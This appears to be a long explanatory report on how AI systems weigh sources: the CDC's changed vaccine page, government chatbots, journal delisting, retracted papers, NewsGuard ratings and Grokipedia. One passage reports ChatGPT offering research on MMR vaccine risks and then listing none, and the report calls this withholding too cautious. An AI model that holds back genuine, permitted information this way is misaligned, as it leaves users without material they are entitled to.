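Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, and his colleagues tested the new wording in an experiment published in *Science* in 2026. They surveyed 2,989 American adults in three groups, as CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes. One group read the old CDC statement, another read the new one, and the third read neither. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government.

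People who read the new wording judged vaccines to be riskier and were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations. They also trusted the CDC less and were more likely to reason in terms of conspiracies. The effect was similar whatever their politics. With roughly 1,000 people per group, a survey can detect average differences of about an eighth of a standard deviation, or perhaps a fifth of a point on this scale, so a statistically clear result may still be small. The researchers measured what people said just after reading a short text, and parents may act differently months later.

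Readers came to trust the CDC less but still moved towards its new position on vaccines. Similarly, if a developer modestly lowered the agency's authority weight, a language model might still absorb the claim, especially if other websites repeated it.

### How AI systems answered

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering only from official government sources. Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, according to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. This design gives government sources an extreme authority weight, because the chatbot is meant to rely on them entirely and disregard all other text.

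For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News. She found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. Under the site's rule, a study in a medical journal can't outweigh a CDC page unless another official source reports it. That rule is workable for passport forms, where the government decides the correct answer, but a government can't decide whether a vaccine causes autism.

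Official sources did not always support the claims of the officials in charge. The chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted some of his other claims. Lotz reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals. Legum called this censorship. The timing makes deliberate intervention plausible, although a badly tuned filter could also give inconsistent results. Either way, whoever runs a chatbot can change its answers within hours without changing its sources or how much weight it gives them.

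IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that a chatbot linked to Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" campaign also departed from official advice, telling a user that the federal dietary guidelines' emphasis on saturated fats and animal proteins contradicted longstanding evidence. The underlying model had presumably learned about nutrition from many sources before anyone adapted it for the campaign.

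The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics informally tested ChatGPT, a commercial chatbot that can draw on sources outside government (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). ChatGPT cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses of measles vaccine, but also answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. In effect, it relied on the agency for the vaccine schedule but contradicted the agency's new position on autism, much as Jetelina and Durkin had separated one part of the CDC from another.

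ChatGPT may have given the same answer without making that distinction, simply because its training data contained decades of articles, including old CDC pages, that rejected a link between vaccines and autism. That reliance on older text would make it right about autism, but it could also make it slow to accept a justified change in the agency's position.

Researchers could separate these explanations by crediting the new CDC text to an unknown blog in half of the trials, much as Khan and colleagues swapped the names of news outlets. If the model moved further towards a link when the text carried the CDC's name, it would still be giving the agency extra authority on vaccines. Researchers should repeat the test with a well-supported correction that the model had not seen in training. If the model rejected this correction as well as the CDC's bad revision, it would just be defaulting to what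 it learned in training.

The Pennsylvania test also suggested that ChatGPT may have been too cautious. When the testers asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, it offered to separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but then listed none. The vaccine can cause fever and, more rarely, seizures brought on by fever. Sceptics can fairly complain if an AI system withholds genuine research because people might misuse it.

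Chatbots also made mistakes about vaccines before the CDC changed its page. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five subjects, including vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Epocrates reports that they rated 22% of the vaccine answers as problematic, which is 11 of 50. Those models are long out of date, but a wrong answer today still doesn't prove that the new page caused it. Proving that would require asking the same model the same questions with and without access to the page.

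Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles that bear on what a model should do when evidence and an official body disagree. In its constitution, its document on how Claude models should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, calls for accurate answers that draw on reliable sources and give each view attention according to its factual support.

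Under Anthropic's principle, a model could reject the new vaccine page and could also have questioned the CDC's guidance on airborne spread in 2020. But a model may overrate its own reading of the evidence, and most official health advice is better than an amateur's review of the literature. OpenAI's wording relies more on the choice of reliable sources, and once an agency has changed, its reliability is in dispute. A developer following either document would still have to decide how much evidence a model needs before it contradicts a health agency, which should probably depend on how the agency reached its position. The CDC's scientists had no part in the new vaccine page, so a model has little reason to assume that the page reflects expert knowledge beyond the published studies.

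## Scholarly journals, delisting and retracted papers

Doctors and developers each had to decide how far to keep trusting the CDC after it changed its vaccine page, but for scientific journals, two companies make that kind of decision for everyone else. Clarivate runs Web of Science, and the publisher Elsevier runs Scopus. These indexes are databases that list the papers in approved journals and track how often other papers cite them. Many universities and funders consider indexing when they judge researchers, so a journal that an index drops, or "delists", can lose many of its authors.

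### How an index removes a journal

Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* sets out 24 quality criteria, including effective peer review (checking by outside experts), suitable editors, and articles that fit the journal's stated subject. Clarivate's own staff apply them. Scopus relies on a board of outside academics, according to Elsevier's *Content policy and selection*, though Elsevier can change decisions after consulting the board. Elsevier also publishes journals that compete for places in Scopus, which is a conflict of interest. Both companies look for signs of careful checking, but neither measures how often a journal's findings turn out to be wrong.

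Clarivate may review a journal after a complaint or after software spots unusual patterns, such as odd citation networks. Clarivate's *Supporting integrity of the scholarly record* reports that its software flagged more than 500 journals in early 2023, and that editors had removed more than 50 of them by 20 March. If Clarivate's editors find a concern valid, they put the journal on hold and stop indexing its new papers. Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* calls a hold neutral, but also reports that about 85% of held journals are eventually delisted. The average hold lasts around six weeks. A hold is therefore a strong warning, much stronger than a flag from the software.

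The public learns very little about why a journal is delisted. Under Clarivate's *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process*, reviews are confidential, and a monthly file lists a removed journal only as an "Editorial De-listing". Scopus gives slightly more detail. Its 2025 list, which the university WIUT copied in *List of Scopus Discontinued Journals* (2026), includes reasons such as "Publication Concerns" and "Outlier behaviour".

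Only the publisher can appeal to Clarivate, and it has to show that the journal met the criteria when Clarivate judged it. Later improvements don't count, and the publisher normally has to wait at least two years before resubmitting the journal. On appeal, Scopus considers only whether its reviewers made significant factual errors. Both treat the result of an appeal as final.

### Fake papers and off-topic papers

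Hindawi was an open-access publisher that Wiley, a much larger one, bought in 2021. Its journals ran many special issues, collections of papers on a theme chosen by a guest editor. These attracted paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers or places on a paper's list of authors. Hindawi's *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (2023) describes how a paper mill would steal or invent a researcher's identity, or pay a real researcher, to propose a special issue on a broad theme. The mill would then submit fabricated papers, supply fake reviews, and collect money from the supposed authors once the guest editor accepted the papers.

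Hindawi's staff noticed suspicious patterns, and in autumn 2022 the company announced that it would retract 511 papers. It also paused all special issues. In March 2023 Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from its Web of Science index. They were among about 82 titles delisted in the index's biggest purge, according to Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate’s Web of Science* (2023). By December Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 papers that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley, which owned Hindawi, put the lost revenue at $35–40 million and decided to drop the Hindawi name. A developer who lowered an AI system's trust only in sources labelled "Hindawi" would therefore miss anything its journals later published under Wiley's name.

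Clarivate also removed the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*, a very large MDPI journal, but for a different reason. It told MDPI that the journal had published articles outside its stated subject. MDPI learned of the removal on 15 March, a month after it took effect, and appealed on 31 March.

Publishing off-topic papers can make a journal less reliable, because editors are worse at judging work outside their field. Hindawi also listed off-topic papers in its retraction notices as one of the signs of manipulation. But an off-topic paper can still be accurate, and a language model learns the same thing from it whichever journal it appeared in. Under Clarivate's current policy, off-topic publishing and fraud would get the same label in the monthly file, so a developer who copied the file would penalise them equally.

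Delisting also does little about papers the index already holds. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals*, counted 11,371 retractions between November 2022 and March 2024. About three quarters of those papers were published in 2022, before Clarivate acted, and Web of Science still held 11,080 of the retracted papers in April 2024. Web of Science and Scopus normally keep a delisted journal's older papers. Elsevier's *The guardians of Scopus* explains that this keeps researchers' citation records stable. Stable records help in judging careers, but they don't show whether the papers are right. A developer who wanted a dated rating would need to find out when a journal's checking failed, because the delisting date shows only when the index responded.

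### eLife

Clarivate's dispute with the biology journal eLife was about how the journal publishes papers, not about false findings. In 2023 eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. It now publishes every paper that its editors send to reviewers, with the reviews and a short assessment that grades the evidence from "exceptional" to "inadequate".

Clarivate put eLife on hold in October 2024, under a policy on journals that publish papers whether or not reviewers support them. The papers that reviewers had supported met all 24 of Clarivate's criteria, according to Retraction Watch's *eLife won’t get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024). Clarivate offered to index only those papers and to stop giving eLife an impact factor, a measure of average citations that many institutions use to rank journals. eLife accepted, and expected 93% of its final papers to stay in the index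 and the other 7%, graded "incomplete" or "inadequate", to drop out. Scopus moved everything eLife had published since 2023 to its collection of preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed.

Clarivate argued that indexing everything would let untrustworthy publishers profit from poor work. This worry is reasonable, since a paper mill could copy eLife's model, publish junk with an honest label, and advertise it as indexed. But it only justifies leaving out the 7%. Withholding the impact factor penalises the other papers too, although Clarivate could reply that an average without a journal's weakest papers would make the journal look better than it is.

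The penalty hurt submissions, which fell from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025, according to Rodgers and Pattinson, two senior eLife staff. The drop was about 80% in China but only 18% in the UK, probably because institutions in some countries rely much more on impact factors. Rodgers and Pattinson also found no change in the significance grades of eLife's published papers. This is weak evidence because eLife's own reviewers and editors assign the grades, but it gives no sign that the journal got worse.

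eLife's assessments are arguably more useful to an AI developer than its place in an index, because they come from experts who read each paper. But Scopus's AI assistant leaves out preprints, so it can't draw on any eLife paper since 2023, including those with "exceptional" evidence. A conventional journal could publish papers as weak as eLife's weakest, keep the reviewers' doubts private, and stay in Scopus, so these rules give journals a reason to hide the information that readers and developers most need.

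### One paper or the whole journal

Retraction works for a fault in a single paper, such as a faked image. When a journal's checks on its papers have failed, it makes more sense to lower the rating of the whole journal, because the papers nobody has investigated become doubtful too.

Suppose a journal has published 1,000 papers and 300 are fabricated. If investigators have retracted 100 of them, 200 of the remaining 900 papers, or 22%, are still fake. Removing only retracted papers would leave all 200 in a training corpus, while removing the whole journal would discard 700 sound papers. Once investigators have retracted 290, only 10 of the remaining 710 papers are fake, about 1.4%, and there is little reason to keep penalising the journal's old papers. A program that treated every retraction as a mark against the journal would trust those papers less after 290 retractions than after 100,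 even though a smaller share of them would be fake. Clarivate doesn't penalise journals for retractions, and usually expects them from a journal that wants to be indexed again.

A warning about a whole journal can also come before its papers are retracted. At Hindawi, the average retracted paper had been up for 526 days before its retraction. About 96% of the retraction notices that Gao and colleagues counted appeared after Clarivate had delisted the 19 journals, so until those notices appeared, the delisting was a better guide than the retraction record.

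In Hindawi's case, the best unit to downgrade was probably the special issue. Gao and colleagues traced 99.7% of the retracted papers to 468 special issues. Hindawi concentrated its investigation on special issues, so their true share of unreliable papers may be lower, but a developer could still have downgraded those 468 first and spared many researchers whose papers were genuine. Downgrading by guest editor would be riskier. Seven editors' names account for nearly a fifth of the retracted papers, but one of them belonged to a doctoral student whose identity had been stolen.

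### Do AI systems notice retractions?

A retraction helps users of an AI system only if the system takes it into account. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access by giving them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asking whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted a lot of public attention, and their journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted, and their explanations were often wrong. They wrongly called a paper retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about valid papers.

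Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Of these, 100 were by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and half of those 100 were still valid. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers named J. Boldt. The chatbots seem to have judged papers partly by their author's reputation. A chatbot can reasonably be more suspicious of Boldt's work, but it shouldn't report a retraction that never happened.

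In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots use retracted papers in their answers. They gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned a retraction in about 46. Grok 3 drew on them in 69 and mentioned a retraction in 32. Because the questions pointed to retracted papers, using them was a fault only when the chatbot failed to warn the user. DeepSeek drew on only one because it invented references in 82 of its answers.

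Tools built for research have done no better. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four of them in June with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only 5. This suggests that much of the problem was missing data, which a company can fix without retraining its model.

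Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether its journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. The three research tools, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not do this for any paper. The scoring was strict and counted calling a paper "heavily criticized" as wrong. SciSpace also failed more clearly by including 8 of the 15 papers in its overviews without a warning. Newer systems may do better than those in any of these tests, especially if they check a paper's status online.

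### Why the notice doesn't reach the copy

AI developers may collect a paper months or years before its journal retracts it, and the retraction notice doesn't change the copy they already have. Authors also post versions on their own websites and on preprint servers, and those copies may carry no warning. The notice is often a separate article, so a model can learn the paper's claims without connecting them to the retraction. Some publishers use vaguer labels, such as "expression of concern". Retraction Watch keeps a large database of retractions by hand, but its co-founder Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review that nobody has the resources to make a complete one.

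Delisting can make this worse. Gao and colleagues found only 2,796 of Hindawi's retraction notices in Web of Science, because Clarivate had stopped indexing some of the journals before most of the notices came out. The index kept listing thousands of retracted papers without their notices, though it may have marked some in other ways.

Even a model trained on Hindawi's retraction notices would learn little about which findings to doubt. Most of the notices use the same template, which states that someone manipulated the publication process and lists general signs of this but doesn't identify the false claims.

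A warning in the text seems to work much better. Thelwall's set of valid papers accidentally included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that developers should attach a paper's status to every copy they store. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, similarly argues that an AI system can't give retracted evidence less weight if the text it receives doesn't mention the retraction. Some AI research assistants leave out retracted papers, but Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, points out that this doesn't help when a user uploads an old, unmarked PDF.

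Removing a claim after training is harder. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found 91 papers in a public training corpus whose journals later retracted them. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the papers' claims, then trained a small version of Olmo 3 to forget the answers to the first set. Its score fell from 88% to 45% on that set but only from 85% to 78% on the other, so it had mostly unlearned particular questions rather than the claims behind them. The starting scores were high partly because the researchers had dropped claims that the model couldn't answer questions about. Another method made a Llama model forget both sets, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%.

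### Closed indexes and open discussion

Either a closed index or an open discussion can be faster. Clarivate's holds average about six weeks, while Wikipedia's editors took two weeks to deprecate archive.today but more than two years to downgrade CNET. A hold has the advantage of keeping new papers out of the index during the review, whereas Wikipedia's editors can usually keep citing a source while they discuss it.

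Wikipedia is far more transparent than Clarivate. A developer can read its archived discussions and ignore a poor reason for a downgrade, such as dislike of a newspaper's politics. Clarivate has some reason for secrecy, because paper mills would try to avoid the warning signs it published. But that only justifies hiding how it detects problems. Once it has decided to delist a journal, it could at least state whether the journal published fake papers or merely strayed from its subject.

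The two also face different kinds of pressure. Clarivate's editors don't need a community's agreement and are less exposed than volunteers to campaigns against individuals, but publishers with a lot of money at stake can negotiate with them in private. Since 2024 Clarivate has considered keeping a journal in the index, or shortening its ban, if the publisher investigates fraud promptly and corrects the record. This encourages publishers to report their own problems, but large publishers can more easily afford the staff to investigate thousands of papers. Size didn't guarantee protection in 2023, when Clarivate's removals included journals from major publishers. But because the negotiations are confidential, outsiders can't check whether a small publisher with the same problem would get the same terms.

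## NewsGuard, Grokipedia and control over ratings

Publishers that disagree with Clarivate can negotiate with it in private. NewsGuard, a New York company that rates news sites, has faced much more public pressure, because a US government agency has investigated it and restricted how large advertising companies use its ratings. One company controls the choice of sources for all of Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, whereas Wikipedia leaves that choice to volunteers.

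### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard employs journalists to judge each site on nine criteria, and a site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives these weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
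| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores below 60, and "generally credible" or better from 75.

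The total score combines accuracy with editorial practices and disclosure. A site that failed only the criteria on false content and responsible reporting would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". A site that published nothing seriously false could score 50 if it issued no corrections, mixed news with opinion, and disclosed nothing about its owners, advertising or staff. NewsGuard generally expects at least one correction a year, so a small, careful site might fail that criterion because it had few errors to correct.

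Real scores show the same problem. Breitbart News, a conservative site, scored 49.5 in June 2024. If the weights were the same then, Breitbart must have passed the 22-point criterion on false content, because no combination of failures that includes it adds up to the 50.5 points the site lost. *The New York Times* fell from 100 to 87.5 that year because NewsGuard thought it did not separate news from opinion clearly enough. A developer who wants to know how often a source is wrong, and whether it corrects its errors, should look at the results on those criteria and ignore the total.

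Before publishing a failing mark, NewsGuard's analysts ask the site for comment, and they include any reply in a written explanation called a Nutrition Label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review each label. Publishers can complain afterwards, and NewsGuard posts their complaints on its website. MailOnline, the *Daily Mail*'s website, objected to its "unreliable" rating, and in 2019 NewsGuard admitted some mistakes and reversed the rating. At about the same time, Wikipedia's editors upheld their deprecation of the same site.

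In *Updates to Ratings*, NewsGuard promises an immediate review when a site changes owners or makes a high-profile error. Under that rule, an analyst would have reviewed CNET as soon as Red Ventures bought it, long before Wikipedia's editors acted. NewsGuard otherwise aims to review every rating at least once a year. It has rated more than 35,000 sources and mentions about 50 journalists who work as analysts. That comes to about 700 sources per analyst each year, or three every working day, so most of the yearly reviews are probably brief.

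A publisher that has changed its practices can ask for a new review. NewsGuard says nearly a quarter of the sites it rates have changed something to get a higher score. Some of these changes, such as starting to publish corrections, may make a site more reliable, but naming its owner doesn't make its articles more accurate.

A site can also pass the false-content criterion if its serious falsehoods are all in the past and it no longer features them. A reformed outlet can therefore regain its standing more easily than under Wikipedia's procedure. The label includes the history of the outlet's ratings, which a developer would need to weigh its older articles.

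NewsGuard takes no money from the publishers it rates. Readers pay $4.95 a month for its browser extension, and technology platforms, advertising companies and AI companies pay to license its data. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but makes NewsGuard dependent on a few kinds of large customer. One of its investors, Publicis, is an advertising company.

### Bias and agreement between raters

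Conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring liberal outlets. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) lists counterexamples: Fox News outscores MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* outscores the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller outscores Daily Kos. NewsGuard chose these pairs itself, so they show only that it doesn't always favour liberal outlets.

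Other raters offer a partial check on NewsGuard. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and combined them into scores from 0 to 1 for 11,520 websites. NewsGuard was one of the six, but its terms kept its ratings out of the published scores. Like NewsGuard, the remaining raters put the Daily Caller (0.47) above Daily Kos (0.41), but they put MSNBC (0.59) above Fox (0.53). NewsGuard therefore rated Fox higher relative to MSNBC than the other raters did, though the NewsGuard comparison is a few years newer.

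The six sets of ratings agreed fairly well overall. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two raters' scores rose and fell together exactly. After the researchers filled in missing ratings with statistical estimates, a single scale of quality accounted for 68% of the variation.

The six sets contained about 17,900 ratings, only one or two per website, so the researchers had many gaps to fill. One set was a list of unreliable sites, and they gave full marks to every site not on it. whatdoesitmean.com therefore got the highest possible score from that set, although professional fact-checkers had given it the lowest. This is the same mistake as treating absence from Wikipedia's perennial sources list as evidence about a source.

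A high correlation can also hide disagreement about particular outlets. Raters agree that the news agency Reuters is better than Natural News, an anti-vaccine conspiracy site, and such easy cases raise the overall figure. They agreed much less about Common Dreams, a left-wing site that Media Bias/Fact Check scored at 0.75 and the fact-checkers at 0.03. Cutoffs also don't transfer between raters. A threshold of 0.60 would label as low quality 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated, but only 29% of those Ad Fontes Media rated, partly because the two rated different kinds of sites.

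Raters might agree because they are all correct, or because they share an outlook. Many are journalists or fact-checkers with similar ideas about good reporting, and some consult each other's work, as Wikipedia's editors did when they cited PolitiFact on Fox. Lin and colleagues think the agreement may reflect real differences in the quality of sources, but acknowledge that combining ratings would not remove a bias that all the raters share.

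Suppose an outlet deserves a score of 60 out of 100, but six raters with the same background share a bias that lowers their scores by 10 points. Each rater also makes an individual error of about 12 points in either direction. The individual errors partly cancel, so the average will usually fall within about 5 points of 50. With sixty such raters, it will usually fall within 2 points of 50. Adding more raters of the same kind would make a developer more confident in a score that is still about 10 points too low.

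To separate accuracy from outlook, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of rater. Blinded checks of randomly chosen articles would be the most direct evidence, and ratings by ordinary readers from opposing political camps could also help.

*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined how NewsGuard's database changed over time and differed between countries. Ratings had been relatively stable since 2022, and American sources consistently scored lower than those elsewhere. In ScienceBlog's *Fact-Checker Bias Claims Debunked*, Lühring says NewsGuard is unlikely to have an inherent bias against conservative sources and attributes their lower ratings to the many right-wing American sites that don't follow professional editorial practices. That may well be true, but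 an analysis of NewsGuard's own database can't show whether its analysts judged those sites correctly.

Stable scores could also mean either that few outlets changed or that NewsGuard was slow to notice when they did. Small changes matter most when a system sorts sources into only two groups. A site that drops from 62.5 to 57.5 because it stops naming its writers would move from "trustworthy" to "untrustworthy", although its reporting was the same. For this reason, Jana Lasser, who worked on both studies, recommends using the full score in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. According to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*, the company has replaced its red and green labels, which split sites at 60, with the numerical score.

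### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

On 20 May 2025 the FTC, which enforces US competition law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, an order for documents that works like a subpoena. The 31-part demand covered NewsGuard's methods, ratings, finances and customers since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages but objected to the demand's breadth, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

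The FTC was investigating whether advertising companies had organised boycotts. An advertiser can avoid any website it likes, but an agreement among competitors to avoid the same ones may break antitrust law. MediaPost's *FTC* (2026) reports that the agency alleges large advertising companies used their trade associations to set a common "brand safety" standard, under which sites with "misinformation" risked losing all their advertising. Such an agreement could be illegal even if every site that lost advertising deserved its bad reputation. NewsGuard could also hold evidence useful to the investigation without having done anything wrong.

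NewsGuard argues that the FTC violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing it for its ratings. In November 2024 Ferguson had accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A federal judge had already blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters in August 2025, finding that the demand was retaliatory. In October the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend that decision while the FTC appealed (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025)).

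The FTC rejected NewsGuard's objections in March 2026. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson wrote that the demand sent to NewsGuard was one of seventeen outstanding, that his remarks showed only his enforcement priorities, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published. His point about the number of demands is reasonable, since anyone seriously investigating advertising boycotts might have wanted NewsGuard's documents. But the recipients included other rating organisations and advocacy groups, and an official who disliked such groups would have sent them demands too.

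The restrictions on NewsGuard's customers are harder to justify. In June 2025 the FTC approved the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the merged company make no agreements to direct advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, which has a very low NewsGuard score, complained that the draft condition did not cover NewsGuard. In September the FTC widened its definition of such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

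Ferguson wrote that the merger would make collusion easier, that several commenters had asked for stronger wording, and that the condition applies to every rating company. But the FTC could have banned agreements between competing advertising companies without classing judgements about accuracy as political. Under the FTC's definition, a finding that a site invented a story counts as a viewpoint, just as a preference for one party does. An outlet with a poor rating had asked the government to restrict the rating's use, and the government did. That comes close to capture, even though NewsGuard still decides the scores.

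The FTC dropped its demand for documents on 16 April 2026. It told the court that a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had removed the need for the documents. The settlement contains much the same restriction, with an exception for advertisers that explicitly ask for such ratings. The FTC has since announced a similar proposed order with Havas. Once that order is final, the restrictions will cover all of the "Big Six" advertising companies named in the agency's complaints.

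*A First Amendment Win*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the end of the demand and criticised the FTC for never specifying which law NewsGuard had allegedly broken. NewsGuard argued that the settlement had left it worse off, because it was losing customers as well as paying lawyers. By January 2026, its legal costs from the demand had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

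NewsGuard had sued the FTC in February 2026. After the FTC dropped the demand, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agency's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and by early October appeals court judges had questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Both the appeal and the underlying lawsuit appear to be undecided as of early December.

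None of the FTC's orders stops an AI company from using NewsGuard's ratings. But Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to technology companies in November 2024 accusing NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government might therefore avoid NewsGuard's ratings, even if they are accurate. Governments can also influence a rater by paying it. NewsGuard once sold data about foreign disinformation to US agencies, though it has signed no such contracts since 2021.

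There is no evidence so far that the pressure has changed any scores. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing outlets that complained to the FTC with similar outlets that didn't. If the complainers' scores had risen faster since May 2025 without a matching improvement in their reporting, NewsGuard would need to explain why. A developer should keep dated copies of any ratings it licenses, so that it can detect later changes and still have ratings to use if the provider raises its prices or closes.

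### Grokipedia's sources

Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would provide "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". His AI company, then called xAI, produced the articles with its Grok model. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) copied almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's in *What did Elon change?*

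Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. About 56% of the articles carried a licence notice acknowledging this, and their text was very similar to the originals. Some of the others also copied whole passages. One article without the notice, about an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". A language model that finds the same claim in both encyclopedias might treat this as independent confirmation, even though one copied the other.

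The two encyclopedias cite different sources, however. Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted the citations using Wikipedia's perennial sources list:

| Wikipedia's rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are very few among millions of citations, and an article about Stormfront could reasonably cite it for its own views. But Wikipedia covers such groups without linking to them, so Grokipedia could have avoided at least some of these citations.

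Grokipedia cites at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of its articles, compared with 0.6% for Wikipedia. This ninefold gap looks more dramatic than the one in the table, partly because Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources and so have more chances to include a blacklisted one. The table's shares of citations are therefore a fairer comparison.

The bigger limitation is that the comparison uses Wikipedia's own list of source ratings. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to follow these ratings, so Wikipedia would score better even if the ratings were wrong. The list also covers only 880 web domains, and most citations on both sites are to sources outside the categories in the table. Grokipedia relies less on news outlets and more on academic and government sources. Among the 100 sites it cites most, 19 are academic, compared with 2 for Wikipedia. If Grokipedia replaced a newspaper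 article with a good journal paper that the list doesn't cover, its share of "generally reliable" citations would fall even though its sourcing had improved.

But that can't explain the larger share of bad sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with the combined ratings from Lin and colleagues. Sites scoring 0.6 or more received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The share going to sites scoring 0.2 or less was three times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. These ratings don't depend on Wikipedia's editors, but could reflect some of the same outlook. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies, though he did this research independently. Neither comparison shows how many of Grokipedia's statements are false, because nobody checked the articles against the facts.

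Wikipedia's editors have been wrong about sources, and a rival encyclopedia with different judgements could help expose their mistakes. But it would need to publish its reasons, as Wikipedia's editors do. At launch, Grokipedia showed a log of Grok's edits only for articles adapted from Wikipedia under licence. The other articles, which had the worst sources, had no log. Grokipedia's owner, Elon Musk, can change the sourcing of hundreds of thousands of articles at once by changing the model's instructions. He has a stake in the content of many of these articles because he owns companies and takes part in politics.

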